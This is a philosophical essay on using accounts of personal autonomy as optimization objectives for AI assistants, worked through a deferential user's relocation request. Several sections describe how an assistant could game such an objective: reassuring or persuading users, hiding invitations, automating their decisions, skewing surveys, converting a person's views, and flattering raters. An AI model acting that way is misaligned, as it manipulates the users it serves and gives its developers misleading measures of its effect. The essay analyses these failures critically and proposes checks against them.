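# Procedural, substantive and relational accounts of autonomy as goals for an AI system

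## What it means to give an AI system a person's autonomy as its goal

Philosophers broadly agree that personal autonomy is self-government. A person governs herself when she acts on motives, reasons and values that are her own. This differs from independence, since she can rely heavily on family and friends and still run her own life. It also differs from the autonomy that engineers ascribe to machines, which Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call functional autonomy. Functional autonomy is the capacity to operate without outside control, and a robot vacuum cleaner has it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive a person's own, and each theory of the conditions a motive must meet is an account of autonomy.

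The disagreement has practical consequences for AI systems meant to support their users. The European Commission's expert group on AI put respect for human autonomy first among its four ethical principles, and a developer could go further and build a system to increase a user's autonomy. Such a system needs an autonomy objective, which defines what it should increase. Different accounts of autonomy yield different objectives, so two such systems may treat the same user quite differently.

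Suppose a user tells an assistant that her partner has a job offer in another city. She says that what matters is what her partner wants, and asks for a letter resigning from her own job and a plan for the move. Earlier conversations suggest that she defers to her partner on most questions. An assistant that aimed only to do what its users ask would write both documents. It is much less clear what an assistant should do if its goal is her autonomy.

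### Hill's Deferential Wife

The relocation request follows a case that the philosopher Thomas Hill published in 1973. Hill's Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She willingly moves to a new city so that he can have a more attractive job, and treats her own friendships and her preferences about where to live as insignificant by comparison. In the passage that opens Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives*, Hill rules out a bargain in which the husband defers to her on other matters. She tends to form no interests or ideals of her own, and ranks the few she has below his. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, also quotes Hill's detail that the wife agrees that women are the mental and physical equals of men, if not their superiors. But she thinks that a woman's proper role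 is to serve her family, and she is "quite glad, and proud, to serve her husband as she does".

Hill's essay, *Servility and self-respect*, starts from two conflicting reactions to the submissive housewife. Something seems morally defective about her, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain. Hill argued that the defect was a failure of self-respect. Later writers have mostly used the case to test accounts of autonomy, because many people feel that the wife lacks autonomy but few can explain why.

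To exclude complicating factors from the test, Garnett assumes that the wife faces no threat of violence and no ruinous divorce, and that she does not defer because every alternative is worse. Garnett admits that these assumptions are unrealistic. An assistant that receives the relocation request cannot make them, or infer from the user's confidence that they hold. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the governance of humanlike AI, points out that a user under coercion may state her decision firmly, and that a user who has gradually handed over her judgement may be entirely satisfied.

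The request is ambiguous in another way. Garnett distinguishes deference, a disposition to do whatever another person merely wants, from love, which gives priority to that person's interests. "What my partner wants is what matters" could express either, or neither. Garnett imagines a woman who seems to obey her husband's every wish, but who chose him because his wishes matched the life she had already planned and would leave him if he proposed a beach hut in Bermuda. Similarly, the user may have wanted to leave her city for years.

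Four kinds of theorist would each ask something different about her. One who equates autonomy with endorsement would ask whether, on reflection, she stands behind her habit of putting her partner first. One who defines autonomy by responsiveness to reasons would ask whether she would recognize a strong enough reason to stay, such as a promotion or a sick parent, and act on it. A theorist who requires certain values or self-respect would ask whether she thinks her own interests count for anything, and might refuse to call a choice of subservience autonomous. One who looks to social position would ask who controls the money, whose name is on the lease, and what her partner could do to her if she said no.

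These theorists can disagree about a case even when they agree on all the facts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Andrea Westlund observes that the wife in Hill's example seems unambivalent about her role, so an account based on wholehearted endorsement may count her as autonomous. Marina Oshana, who defines autonomy by social position, holds that the wife lacks autonomy because she *is* subservient, whatever she may want.

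### The basic distinctions

Local autonomy is autonomy in a single choice, while global autonomy concerns the course of a life. A teenager whose parents have picked her school, her subjects and her future profession may still decide for herself what to read tonight. The philosopher Diana Meyers argues that an oppressive upbringing often leaves people able to decide particular matters well but narrows what they can imagine doing with their lives. In the relocation request, the letter is one choice, but the habit of deferring spans years. An assistant that aimed only at local autonomy could find nothing wrong with any of the user's requests and fail to notice that habit.

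A person can also autonomously choose a life with less autonomy. Garnett's example is a woman who has always dreamt of military service, enlists freely, and then cannot leave her post because the army shoots deserters. Garnett thinks the wife in Hill's example may likewise govern herself in choosing a deferential marriage but not within it. This differs from the contrast between local and global autonomy, since a single deferential choice can have both features at once. Whoever writes an autonomy objective has to decide whether the system should give weight to autonomy in making the choice, in the life chosen, or in both.

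Autonomy can be a threshold or a matter of degree. Driving ability can be judged in both ways, since everyone with a licence is good enough to drive but some licensed drivers are far better than others. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat the full capacity for self-determination as a threshold that most people cross between infancy and adulthood, after which they have a full right to self-determination. Marilyn Friedman treats autonomy as both. In her view, a woman whose preference for a subservient role reflects her deepest commitments passes the threshold but is less autonomous than women who reject the norms behind that role.

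Whether autonomy is a threshold or a matter of degree is partly a question of classification for a philosopher. It matters much more for an optimizer, a system that searches for whichever action scores best on its objective. With a threshold objective, the system has nothing further to do for a user who has reached the threshold, and if it serves many people, it gains most from helping those just below. With an objective that comes in degrees, the system can always gain more, even by trying to increase the autonomy of a contented user with a settled life.

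Daventry defines a substantive theory of autonomy as one that limits the values, desires or similar attitudes a person can have while being fully autonomous. A content-neutral theory sets no such limit. Suppose that a man joins a religious order and vows to obey its superior. On a content-neutral account, the vow can be autonomous if he reached it in the right way, for instance by reflecting on it and endorsing it. An account is procedural if it makes autonomy depend only on how a person formed or endorsed a choice. A strong substantive account may deny that the vow is autonomous because of what he vowed. A weak substantive account allows it if he has an attitude such as self-respect or self-trust. The theories also disagree about the wife in Hill's example. On Natalie Stoljar's substantive theory, she is not autonomous, because false norms about a woman's worth motivate her. A content-neutral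 theorist can call her fully autonomous if she has the right capacities for reflection and does not feel alienated from her wish to serve.

The last distinction is about the role other people play in a person's autonomy. For example, a woman might live with a brother who controls all the household's money. On a causally relational account, this arrangement reduces her autonomy only if it weakens her confidence or her habit of thinking for herself. On a constitutively relational account, social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so she may think as clearly as anyone and still lack autonomy because her brother decides what she can do.

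An account of autonomy can be relational and also procedural or substantive, because the labels address separate questions. "Procedural" and "substantive" describe what autonomy requires of a person's choices and attitudes, while the relational question is whether social conditions help cause autonomy or are part of what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of several combinations. Friedman's account is procedural and causally relational, since relationships help or hinder the reflection that makes a choice autonomous. Westlund's is also content-neutral but constitutively relational, because an autonomous person must be disposed to answer to other people for her commitments, whatever those are. Carolyn McLeod requires a justified, morally loaded self-trust, which makes her account weakly substantive. It is also constitutively relational, because the trust must fit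 the facts about a person's competence. The encyclopedia classes all strong substantive accounts as constitutively relational, because they require a preference to match something outside the person's own mind.

So an instruction to build "relational autonomy" into an assistant leaves most of the design undecided. An assistant built on Friedman's version might encourage the user to talk the move over with a friend, to aid her own reflection. One built on Oshana's would check whether she has the power to refuse.

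### Judging by a definition and optimizing it

A definition of autonomy can do well in all these debates and still make a poor objective. Philosophers test a definition by applying it to a described person, who stays fixed, and asking whether the verdict seems right. An optimizer can change the person, her circumstances or the measurement until the definition counts as satisfied.

To illustrate the difference, let *x* stand for a person together with her circumstances, and let *D*(*x*) equal 1 if the definition counts her as autonomous and 0 otherwise. A philosopher evaluates *D* for the person as she is. A system chooses an action *a*, which produces a new state *x*(*a*), and then receives a score *M*(*a*) from a survey, a human rater or a classifier. It picks the action with the highest score. The philosopher needs *D* to be right about the cases people raise, but the system's designer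 needs it to be right about every state the system can bring about. The designer also needs *M* to agree with *D* in those states, especially where *M* is highest.

Suppose the objective is wholehearted endorsement, and the user in the relocation request has some mild doubts. The assistant can meet the objective by talking her out of her doubts or by talking her into staying, as long as she ends up wholehearted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions toward those the model suggested, and the same could happen to someone writing a resignation letter. Philosophers have long discussed a hypnotist who implants exactly the pattern of desires that an endorsement theory requires. They treat the case as a counterexample and a reason to revise the theory, but a system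 with that theory as its objective could use a milder version of the hypnotist's method to achieve it.

An assistant can game other definitions by changing the user's circumstances. If the objective rewards a larger number of options, the assistant can pad its plan with jobs and flats that the user would never take. If it penalises deference to the user's partner, the assistant could score well by setting the couple against each other. Often the easiest method is to influence the measurement. An assistant that asks "Are you comfortable with this decision?" straight after an encouraging message will get more yeses than one that asks a week later. Recommender systems have already had problems with proxies that diverge from their targets. YouTube used watch time as a proxy for relevance, and journalists reported in 2018 that its algorithm was leading viewers to increasingly extreme videos.

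A second reason for caution, which would remain even if nobody could game the definition, is that judging someone to lack autonomy does not imply that anyone should do something about it. Many accounts of autonomy grew out of the question of when to leave people alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who began the current debate in the 1970s, wanted to know which kind of individual freedom deserves protection, and their accounts serve to shield some decisions from paternalistic interference. If such an account becomes a system's objective, every shortfall in autonomy becomes a reason to act. Friedman notes that autonomy is only one value among several, and that a person may knowingly rank her own future autonomy below something else she cares about. A system that maximizes autonomy will not take that ranking into account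 unless its designer provides for it.

These problems become more serious the harder the system optimizes. An assistant that consults a definition of autonomy while choosing between two draft replies has little scope to change anyone, but a model trained on the same definition over millions of conversations has much more, and its designers may not notice how it has learned to satisfy the definition. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open technical problem, noting that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend.

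### Authenticity, agency and competence

A designer might start with the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), which over 100 experts helped to produce. It describes autonomy as self-rule, meaning that a person is really able to choose goals that fit her values and to guide her conduct by them. Autonomy has two parts, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that her values and motives are genuinely her own and do not result from manipulation or deception. Agency means that she has the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out her choices. Competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both.

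Carina Prunkl, one of that report's two lead writers, had distinguished authenticity from agency in earlier work. Prunkl calls authenticity the internal dimension of autonomy, because it depends mainly on conditions within the person, and treats the dispute between procedural and substantive accounts as a dispute about authenticity. Agency is the external dimension and depends on freedoms and real opportunities, which vary with a person's legal, economic and political surroundings. Prunkl introduced the distinction because AI guidelines use "autonomy" for quite different demands, such as a ban on manipulation and a requirement that humans keep control over decisions.

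In the relocation request, authenticity and agency call for different help. To support authenticity, the assistant might ask the user what she herself wants from the move. To support agency, it might check whether she could afford to stay, or find out what jobs the new city offers her. Competence complicates both, since an assistant that produces the whole plan helps the user carry out her choice today but takes away some practice in planning. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

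The definition is still incomplete as an autonomy objective. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have no consensus definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI, and that autonomy is hard to assess in practice. Most of the difficulty comes from the words "one's own". Excluding manipulation and deception rules out some motives, but Hill describes nobody manipulating or deceiving the Deferential Wife. She grew up with certain ideas about a woman's role, as everyone grows up with some ideas, and she is glad to live by them. The accounts disagree about whether those values are her own, so a designer who copies the definition into a system still has to choose between the accounts.

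## Defining autonomy as acting on motives one endorses

On an endorsement account of autonomy, a motive is a person's own if she stands behind it on reflection, whatever it moves her to do. A developer has reason to like this account because a system built on it needs no view about how its users should live. But an assistant that talks to someone every day can change which motives she endorses.

### Frankfurt's addicts

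The best-known version comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as smoke a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or be rid of a first-order desire. He calls the desire that moves someone to act that person's will, and a desire that a particular desire be one's will a second-order volition. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but not want it to lead him to take the drug. He would then have a second-order desire without a matching second-order volition.

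Frankfurt then compares addicts who cannot resist their cravings. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to move him, but the craving always does instead. The wanton addict has the same craving but does not care which of his desires moves him, although he may plan cleverly to get the drug. The willing addict is glad of his craving and wants it to move him. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) describes the capacity that the wanton fails to use: a person can be absorbed in a feeling and at the same time step back from it, observe it, and approve or disapprove of it.

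The unwilling addict does not govern himself when he takes the drug. The willing addict is a harder case. Scanlon explains that, for Frankfurt, the willing addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on. Knutzen (2020) notes in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* that Frankfurt extended the theory from free will to autonomy in a later essay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), strict endorsement theories count an addict as autonomous if he has no objection to his addiction, even though he could not resist it.

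Someone writing an autonomy objective has to decide whether it is enough that a person endorses the motives she acts on. The user in the relocation request may endorse her habit of deferring and yet be unable to stop if she changed her mind. An objective that measures only whether she endorses her motives would count her as fully autonomous and give the assistant no reason to protect her ability to stop.

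Frankfurt describes someone rather like her in a footnote. A man admires a friend so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves the friend, without knowing what that desire is. Frankfurt treats him as a non-standard case, because a person who wants a desire to be his will must normally already have that desire. But an assistant with deferential users would meet such people regularly. A user who says "What my partner wants is what matters" endorses a motive before knowing what it will be.

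### What endorses the endorsement?

Suppose the user wants to do as her partner wishes and also wants to be the kind of person who does. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order desire like this should have any authority. It is just another desire, and she may not care about it, in which case she is a wanton with respect to that desire. If a higher desire has to back it, that desire needs backing too, and so on without end.

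Frankfurt had anticipated this regress. In 1971 he answered that a person can end the series by identifying "decisively" with a desire, after which no further question about it remains for her to ask. Watson called this arbitrary, since the person simply refuses to consider any higher-order desires. And if decisive commitment is what ends the series, the hierarchy seems unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Watson thought they usually do this. Someone deciding whether to move asks whether moving is worthwhile, and seldom asks which of her desires she wants to act on.

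Frankfurt's later work tried again, using the ideas of wholeheartedness and satisfaction. A wholehearted person is not on both sides of an inner conflict. Satisfaction with one's motives is the absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards them, a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. This gives the regress a better stopping point, because an absence doesn't need to be endorsed. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, still doubts that these ideas solve the problem.

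As a goal for an AI system, however, satisfaction is worse than the decisive commitment it replaced. Commitment requires a user to make up her mind, but she can become satisfied just because reassurance or tiredness has removed her restlessness. Frankfurt also thought that being unable to will otherwise is the best sign of where a person stands. An assistant that followed this view would see nothing wrong when a user could not bring herself to refuse her partner, provided she was content.

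Watson's own solution was to replace higher-order desires with values. To value something is to think it good, and people sometimes want things that they do not think good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would say, when calm and honest with herself, make up a good and defensible life. She acts freely when those values determine what she does. Watson's regress stops at her values because, although she can criticize some of them from the standpoint of others, she cannot step back from all of them at once without losing any standpoint from which to judge.

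In one of Watson's examples, which applies directly to the relocation request, a person may be reluctant to move away from her family purely because of how she grew up, while seeing no good reason to stay. Her reluctance is then only a desire, even if it comes with guilt and moral language. An assistant could ask the user whether her deference is a habit of this sort or something she would defend. Watson also warns that a strong desire can affect someone's judgement while it lasts, so the assistant would do better to ask when the user is calm than during an argument about the move.

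Defining autonomy by a person's values also raises difficulties. Frankfurt described a mother who concludes that she ought to give up her child for adoption, finds that she cannot, and may be glad of it. Her love for the child seems at least as much her own as the judgement it overrides. A person may also value what an unjust upbringing taught her to value, and Watson's theory gives no reason to treat those values differently from any others.

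### Where the endorsement came from

The hypnotist described earlier seems to be running his victim's life, even when the victim meets Frankfurt's or Watson's conditions. He can make the victim meet all of Frankfurt's conditions by implanting a desire along with its endorsement, and could make the victim meet Watson's by implanting values as well.

Frankfurt accepted that the victim could still be autonomous. On accounts like his, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the origin of someone's higher-order attitudes is irrelevant, and she need not have done anything to bring them about. This view has some merit, because nobody chooses the influences that first form her, and if outside causes disqualified a motive, no motive would qualify. Frankfurt's position is therefore defensible as a rule for judging people's autonomy, but it would not be safe as an instruction for an AI system.

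Gerald Dworkin was less willing to ignore where a person's motives come from. In 1976 he held that a person is not autonomous if he identifies with his motives because others have influenced him so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". By 1988 Dworkin had shifted his emphasis from endorsement to the capacity for it. His later definition, which Knutzen quotes, describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. A person's choices must come from this capacity under procedural independence, meaning without coercion, manipulation or similar interference. She need not identify with her motives, as long as she could change them. One clear advantage for a designer is that an assistant would not increase a user's autonomy, on this definition, just by making her more contented with her motives.

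It is hard to say which influences violate procedural independence without already assuming an account of autonomy. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) follow a definition on which rational persuasion preserves autonomy because the persuaded person understands how and why her beliefs changed, and so comes to endorse the new ones authentically. But if a designer defines real endorsement as endorsement without manipulation, it would be circular to define manipulation as influence that fails to produce real endorsement. Jones and Bergen also doubt that there is always a sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation, for instance when someone argues a case by choosing which facts to mention. An assistant has to make the same kind of choice even when describing a new city to a user.

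John Christman's historical test does not need a list of bad influences, because it relies on the person's own reaction to her history. In the 1990 and 1991 version, a desire is authentically hers if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. The 2009 version requires that critical reflection on how the desire arose would not alienate her from it. She is alienated if she judges the desire negatively or has a negative emotional reaction to it. Christman also requires that she be competent at reflection. The hypnotist's victim would probably fail this test if someone told him what had happened, unless the hypnotist had also made him indifferent to being hypnotized.

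Paul Benson objected that an ordinary upbringing can have the same effect as that extra precaution. His example is an eighteen-year-old college student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on her hair and cosmetics. The fashion industry's norms are so deeply ingrained in her that she would probably not have resisted them even if she had watched herself acquiring them. Benson was criticizing Christman's earlier version, but the later one seems open to a similar objection, because the student would judge her history by standards she got from it. Hill's Deferential Wife could pass Christman's test in the same way, as could many people with adaptive preferences, which they have adjusted to fit poor options.

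Such people can still pass Friedman's threshold. On Friedman's account, reflection need not be conscious or deliberate, and emotions can be a form of it. Reflection can end in wholehearted endorsement, half-hearted endorsement or rejection. In one of Friedman's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a woman stays in an abusive marriage because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage. If she really cares about those norms, her choice passes the threshold for autonomy. Friedman says that coercive conditions make her reflections a less reliable guide to what she cares about, but do not make it impossible for her to know.

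Friedman ranks women who reject such norms as more autonomous still, so an AI system rewarded for every increase in autonomy could raise its score by talking the woman out of her convictions. It would then be arguing against certain values, even though the theory it was applying places no limit on what an autonomous person may value.

### Turning endorsement into a score

A simple score shows how a system might pursue endorsement. The formula is only an illustration. For each thing a person does in some period, let *w* be its importance to her. Let *e* be 1 if she endorses the motive she acted on, 0 if she rejects it, and 0.5 if she is half-hearted. Her score is the importance-weighted share of her actions whose motives she endorses:

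*E* = (sum of *w* × *e*) ÷ (sum of *w*)

Suppose the user does four things in a month that matter to her. She takes on a project at work (importance 4) and goes running (1), and she endorses her motives for both. She also turns down her friends' invitations because her partner dislikes them (3), and approves whatever her partner wants to spend from their savings (2). She wishes she did neither of these. The actions whose motives she endorses have a total importance of 5 out of 10, so her score is 0.5. An assistant could raise it in several ways.

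| What the assistant does | Importance of actions counted | Importance of endorsed actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Helps her accept the invitations | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Persuades her to endorse turning them down | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Hides the invitations | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Hides the invitations and approves the spending automatically | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

The assistant gets the same score whether it helps her see her friends or persuades her not to mind if she doesn't. The assistant with the perfect score has removed half of what mattered in her month, including her only say over the savings. Counting endorsed actions instead of measuring their share would stop the assistant from raising its score by hiding things, but it could then raise its score by filling her month with small errands she endorses.

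None of these methods is always bad. The assistant might persuade her by pointing out that these friends keep borrowing money and never repay it. A person may also want an occasion for conflict removed, as when people bind themselves in advance. But the score is the same whether she asked for the invitations to disappear or never knew they existed.

Christman's test solves only part of this problem. Suppose that *e* is 1 only if the user endorses her motive and would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on how it arose. Helping her accept the invitations passes, since she already wanted to see her friends. Persuading her to endorse turning them down fails if she would be angry to learn how the assistant did it, for example by flattering her or leaving out something kind a friend had written. Her score then returns to 0.5. But the persuasion passes if it worked so slowly or thoroughly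 that she would look back on it with gratitude.

Hiding the invitations also passes Christman's test, because the test applies only to desires a person has, and an invitation she never saw gave her no desire to examine. She might be furious to discover the filter, but that would not affect the score. To close this gap, a designer would have to extend the test to the assistant's conduct and ask whether she would object if she learned everything it had done to shape her choices.

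### Predicting a judgement while changing it

The example assumes that the assistant knows what the user would endorse on reflection. In practice, it has to guess from her messages, her behaviour and her answers to its questions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats a person's preferences as a hidden state that changes while the system tries to infer it, and reviews evidence that people often construct preferences on the spot. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than its mortality rate, even though the probabilities are identical. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. So if an assistant helps the user send her resignation letter and then asks whether she endorses the decision, her answer may partly result from having sent it.

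Even with better data, the designer would still have to decide at what point in time the user's endorsement counts. The user may see the move differently today, after six months of conversations with the assistant, and after a year in the new city. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this choice using mathematical models in which a person's way of evaluating outcomes can change and the AI system can influence that change.

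In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is higher from the third step onwards if it converts him. An assistant that added up endorsements in this way could make a user miserable in one conversation if the user would then contentedly defer to it for years.

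Judging everything by Bob's final attitudes is even worse, because it ignores his original objection. Carroll and colleagues compare this with standard training from human feedback, in which people judge a language model's answers after reading them. The model can get higher ratings by flattering the judges or hiding information from them. Kanwal and Tran's proposed constraint on reflective endorsement has a similar weakness. It limits how dissatisfied a person may be with what has happened, judged by her preferences at the end of the period, which the system has had the whole period to influence.

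A designer might therefore rely on the attitudes the person had at the start. That removes the reward for converting Bob, but it can lock people into views they would otherwise outgrow. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what its user likes while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. This method also doesn't guarantee that the person stays as he was. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

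Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards objectionable influence or is impractically cautious. One of their own proposals permits a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction. In some of their examples, including Bob's, this rules out everything except inaction. These are toy models, so they cannot measure how often a deployed assistant would misbehave. But in them, a system can have exact information about how a person evaluates things at every moment and still have an incentive to change him.

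They also point out that the mathematics may not determine which influence is acceptable. If the story changes but the numbers stay the same, changing Bob's mind can look desirable. An endorsement objective has the same problem, because a user who has learned something and a user whom the assistant has worn down can produce the same score.

### What to expect, and how to check

An assistant with this objective would work best for someone like the unwilling addict. If a user hates how much time she spends on her phone, the assistant can raise her score honestly by helping her do what she would rather do. If a user wholeheartedly defers to her partner, the assistant would write the resignation letter and the plan and find nothing to improve. Friedman could defend that as respect for what the user cares about, and Benson could object that her upbringing had decided this for her.

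The user with doubts is most at risk. To help her act on them, the assistant might have to get her to raise a painful subject with her partner and find out whether she could keep her job, and her partner might still refuse to discuss it. Alternatively, it could reassure her in a paragraph. If both approaches raise her score by the same amount, strong optimization will favour reassurance, which is easier. The assistant would probably seem kind as it described the new city in terms she likes and mentioned her old friends less often. It would never have to tell her anything false, and she might sincerely report that she had stopped feeling torn.

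Her endorsement score would only go up, so the developer needs a comparison with people the system has not influenced. The developer could randomly assign new users to this assistant or an ordinary one with no autonomy objective. Some months later, it could describe the same decisions to both groups, such as turning down a friend because a partner dislikes her, and ask whether they would endorse them. If the assistant has mostly helped people act on what they already cared about, the groups should give similar answers but behave differently. If it has mostly changed their minds, they may behave alike but endorse different decisions.

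The developer can then rescore the users' actions by the comparison group's standards. Suppose the comparison group, like the user at the start, rejects turning down friends to please a partner. Helping her accept the invitations still scores 0.8, but the score for persuading her to endorse turning them down falls back to 0.5. Rescoring does not reveal the hidden invitations, so the developer also has to report the total importance of the actions counted. In the example, that total fell from 10 to 7, and then to 5 once the assistant also took over the spending decisions. The developer should also keep the results out of training, or the system may learn to shift whatever attitudes the survey leaves out.

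Kanwal and Tran propose building a similar comparison into the objective. Their constraint limits how far a person's expected preferences may move from what they would have been under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. This would rule out rapid conversion, but an equally large change for good reasons would count just as much against the limit. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. For example, an educational system might be compared with a human tutor.

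A difference between the groups is a reason to investigate, not proof of a problem, since people also change their minds when they learn something. Independent reviewers would need to read the conversations behind the largest shifts. Finding no difference does not rule out a problem either. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Hill's Deferential Wife, for example, would give the same answer in either group.

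## Defining autonomy as responding to reasons

On an endorsement account, autonomy depends only on how a person's motives fit her other attitudes, so a user can count as autonomous while being badly wrong about her situation. Suppose the user in the relocation request believes that her employer forbids remote work, but the employer dropped that rule last month. She may wholeheartedly endorse resigning when she has a good reason not to. An assistant whose goal was reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognize and act on reasons for and against an action, would tell her about the change. But it would also need a view about which considerations are good reasons, and a developer who chose endorsement probably wanted to avoid that.

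### Actual reasons and one's own reasoning

Two different views describe autonomy as responding to reasons. The first, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Susan Wolf and to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, among others, holds that a person governs herself only if her motives respond to a wide enough range of the reasons that actually exist. The encyclopedia suggests two ideas that may support this view. One is that someone who does a thing very badly may not be doing it at all, and that this could be true of governing oneself. The other is that people can authorize an action under a mistaken description. If a user signs a lease because she thinks she can cancel it at any time, in a sense she has not agreed to the two-year commitment.

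Alfred Mele instead emphasizes a person's own reasoning, as does John Christman in the part of his account that requires competent reflection. She must be able to assess her motives against her other beliefs and desires, and to change those that fail the assessment. Indoctrination that left her unable to question her attitudes would destroy this ability, but ordinary false beliefs need not.

*A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) discusses two of Mele's characters who show how far the views can diverge. Connie picks an investment plan after the company selling it deceives her. King George rules by decree, but his ministers select what he hears so that he decrees what they want. Both reason well from the evidence they have. Knutzen concludes that they hold their beliefs autonomously but are only partly autonomous overall, because they invest and rule in ways they have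 good reason not to.

An assistant that aimed only to improve King George's reasoning could help him draft consistent decrees. One that aimed to make him respond to actual reasons would tell him about the ministers. The second goal seems clearly better on matters of fact like this. It is harder to defend on questions of value, where the assistant may be steering him as the ministers do.

### A high bar for recognizing reasons and a low one for acting on them

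Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives the most detailed account. Fischer and Ravizza ask what a person would do if she had sufficient reason to act differently and the same mechanism were operating. A mechanism is the way an action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or hypnosis. They don't require her to always respond correctly, since people are responsible for many things they do against their better judgement, but a single correct response in some imaginable scenario is not enough. They settle on moderate reasons-responsiveness, which sets a higher standard for recognizing reasons than for acting on them.

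Receptivity, or recognizing reasons, has to be regular, meaning that the reasons a person would recognize must form a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows her values and beliefs. Some of them must be moral reasons. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) illustrates regularity with Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he would not see $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason too, he has not grasped what is wrong with $1,000. Reactivity, or acting on reasons, can be much weaker. The same mechanism need only lead the person to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible scenario.

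The mechanism must also be the person's own. If someone secretly controls a person's practical reasoning, as in *The Manchurian Candidate*, that reasoning may respond to reasons without being the person's own. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which requires certain beliefs about their agency and its effects in the world. A user who thinks of every household decision as her partner's may not have taken responsibility for her own way of deciding.

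In an invented example, a user faces ten situations over a year in which she has sufficient reason not to go along with her partner, such as a loan to his brother that they cannot afford, or a weekend when her sister needs her. She recognizes the reason in eight of them and acts on it in one. If the eight reasons she recognizes form an understandable pattern, and she makes up her mind in the same way each time, she meets the standards for both receptivity and reactivity. But a system that maximizes her rate of correct responses would score her at 0.1 out of 1.

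In the example, she fails to recognize a reason in two situations, and in seven she recognizes one but does not act on it. More information would therefore help her very little. That system would concentrate on getting her to act, because it has most to gain there, and pressure may work faster than anything that strengthens her own resolve.

Some philosophers think Fischer and Ravizza set the standard for acting on reasons too low. In Mele's example, Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but he would have gone out if the house had caught fire. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying in, unlike someone with a truly irresistible urge, although they would not be inclined to blame him. Michael McKenna would require a person to react to reasons in more than one scenario.

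Coates and Swenson leave open the threshold for being responsive to reasons. Above it, they measure how responsive a person is by how different the world would have to be before the person acted on a sufficient reason. They imagine a friend, Marcia, who has promised to collect you from the airport but stays on the couch because of her depression. She would still have got up for a million dollars or a fire. Thomas breaks the same promise to watch a favourite film, and presumably a much smaller change would have been enough for him to keep it.

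This idea is more useful for an autonomy objective than a count of correct responses. If only a disaster would make the user refuse her partner, an assistant could help her reach the point where an unaffordable loan was enough reason to refuse. The objective would not require her to refuse him any particular number of times.

### From responsibility to autonomy

Fischer and Ravizza's account explains when people are morally responsible, so the reasons it considers are mainly moral. A designer who uses it to define autonomy has to broaden it, because someone running her own life also has to respond to reasons that concern her own good and, as Knutzen adds, to evidence for her beliefs. The verdict on Fred is also harder to accept when the account is used this way. Fischer and Ravizza can call him responsible and then decline to blame him, but they have no similar way to make it less odd to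 say that he governs his own life.

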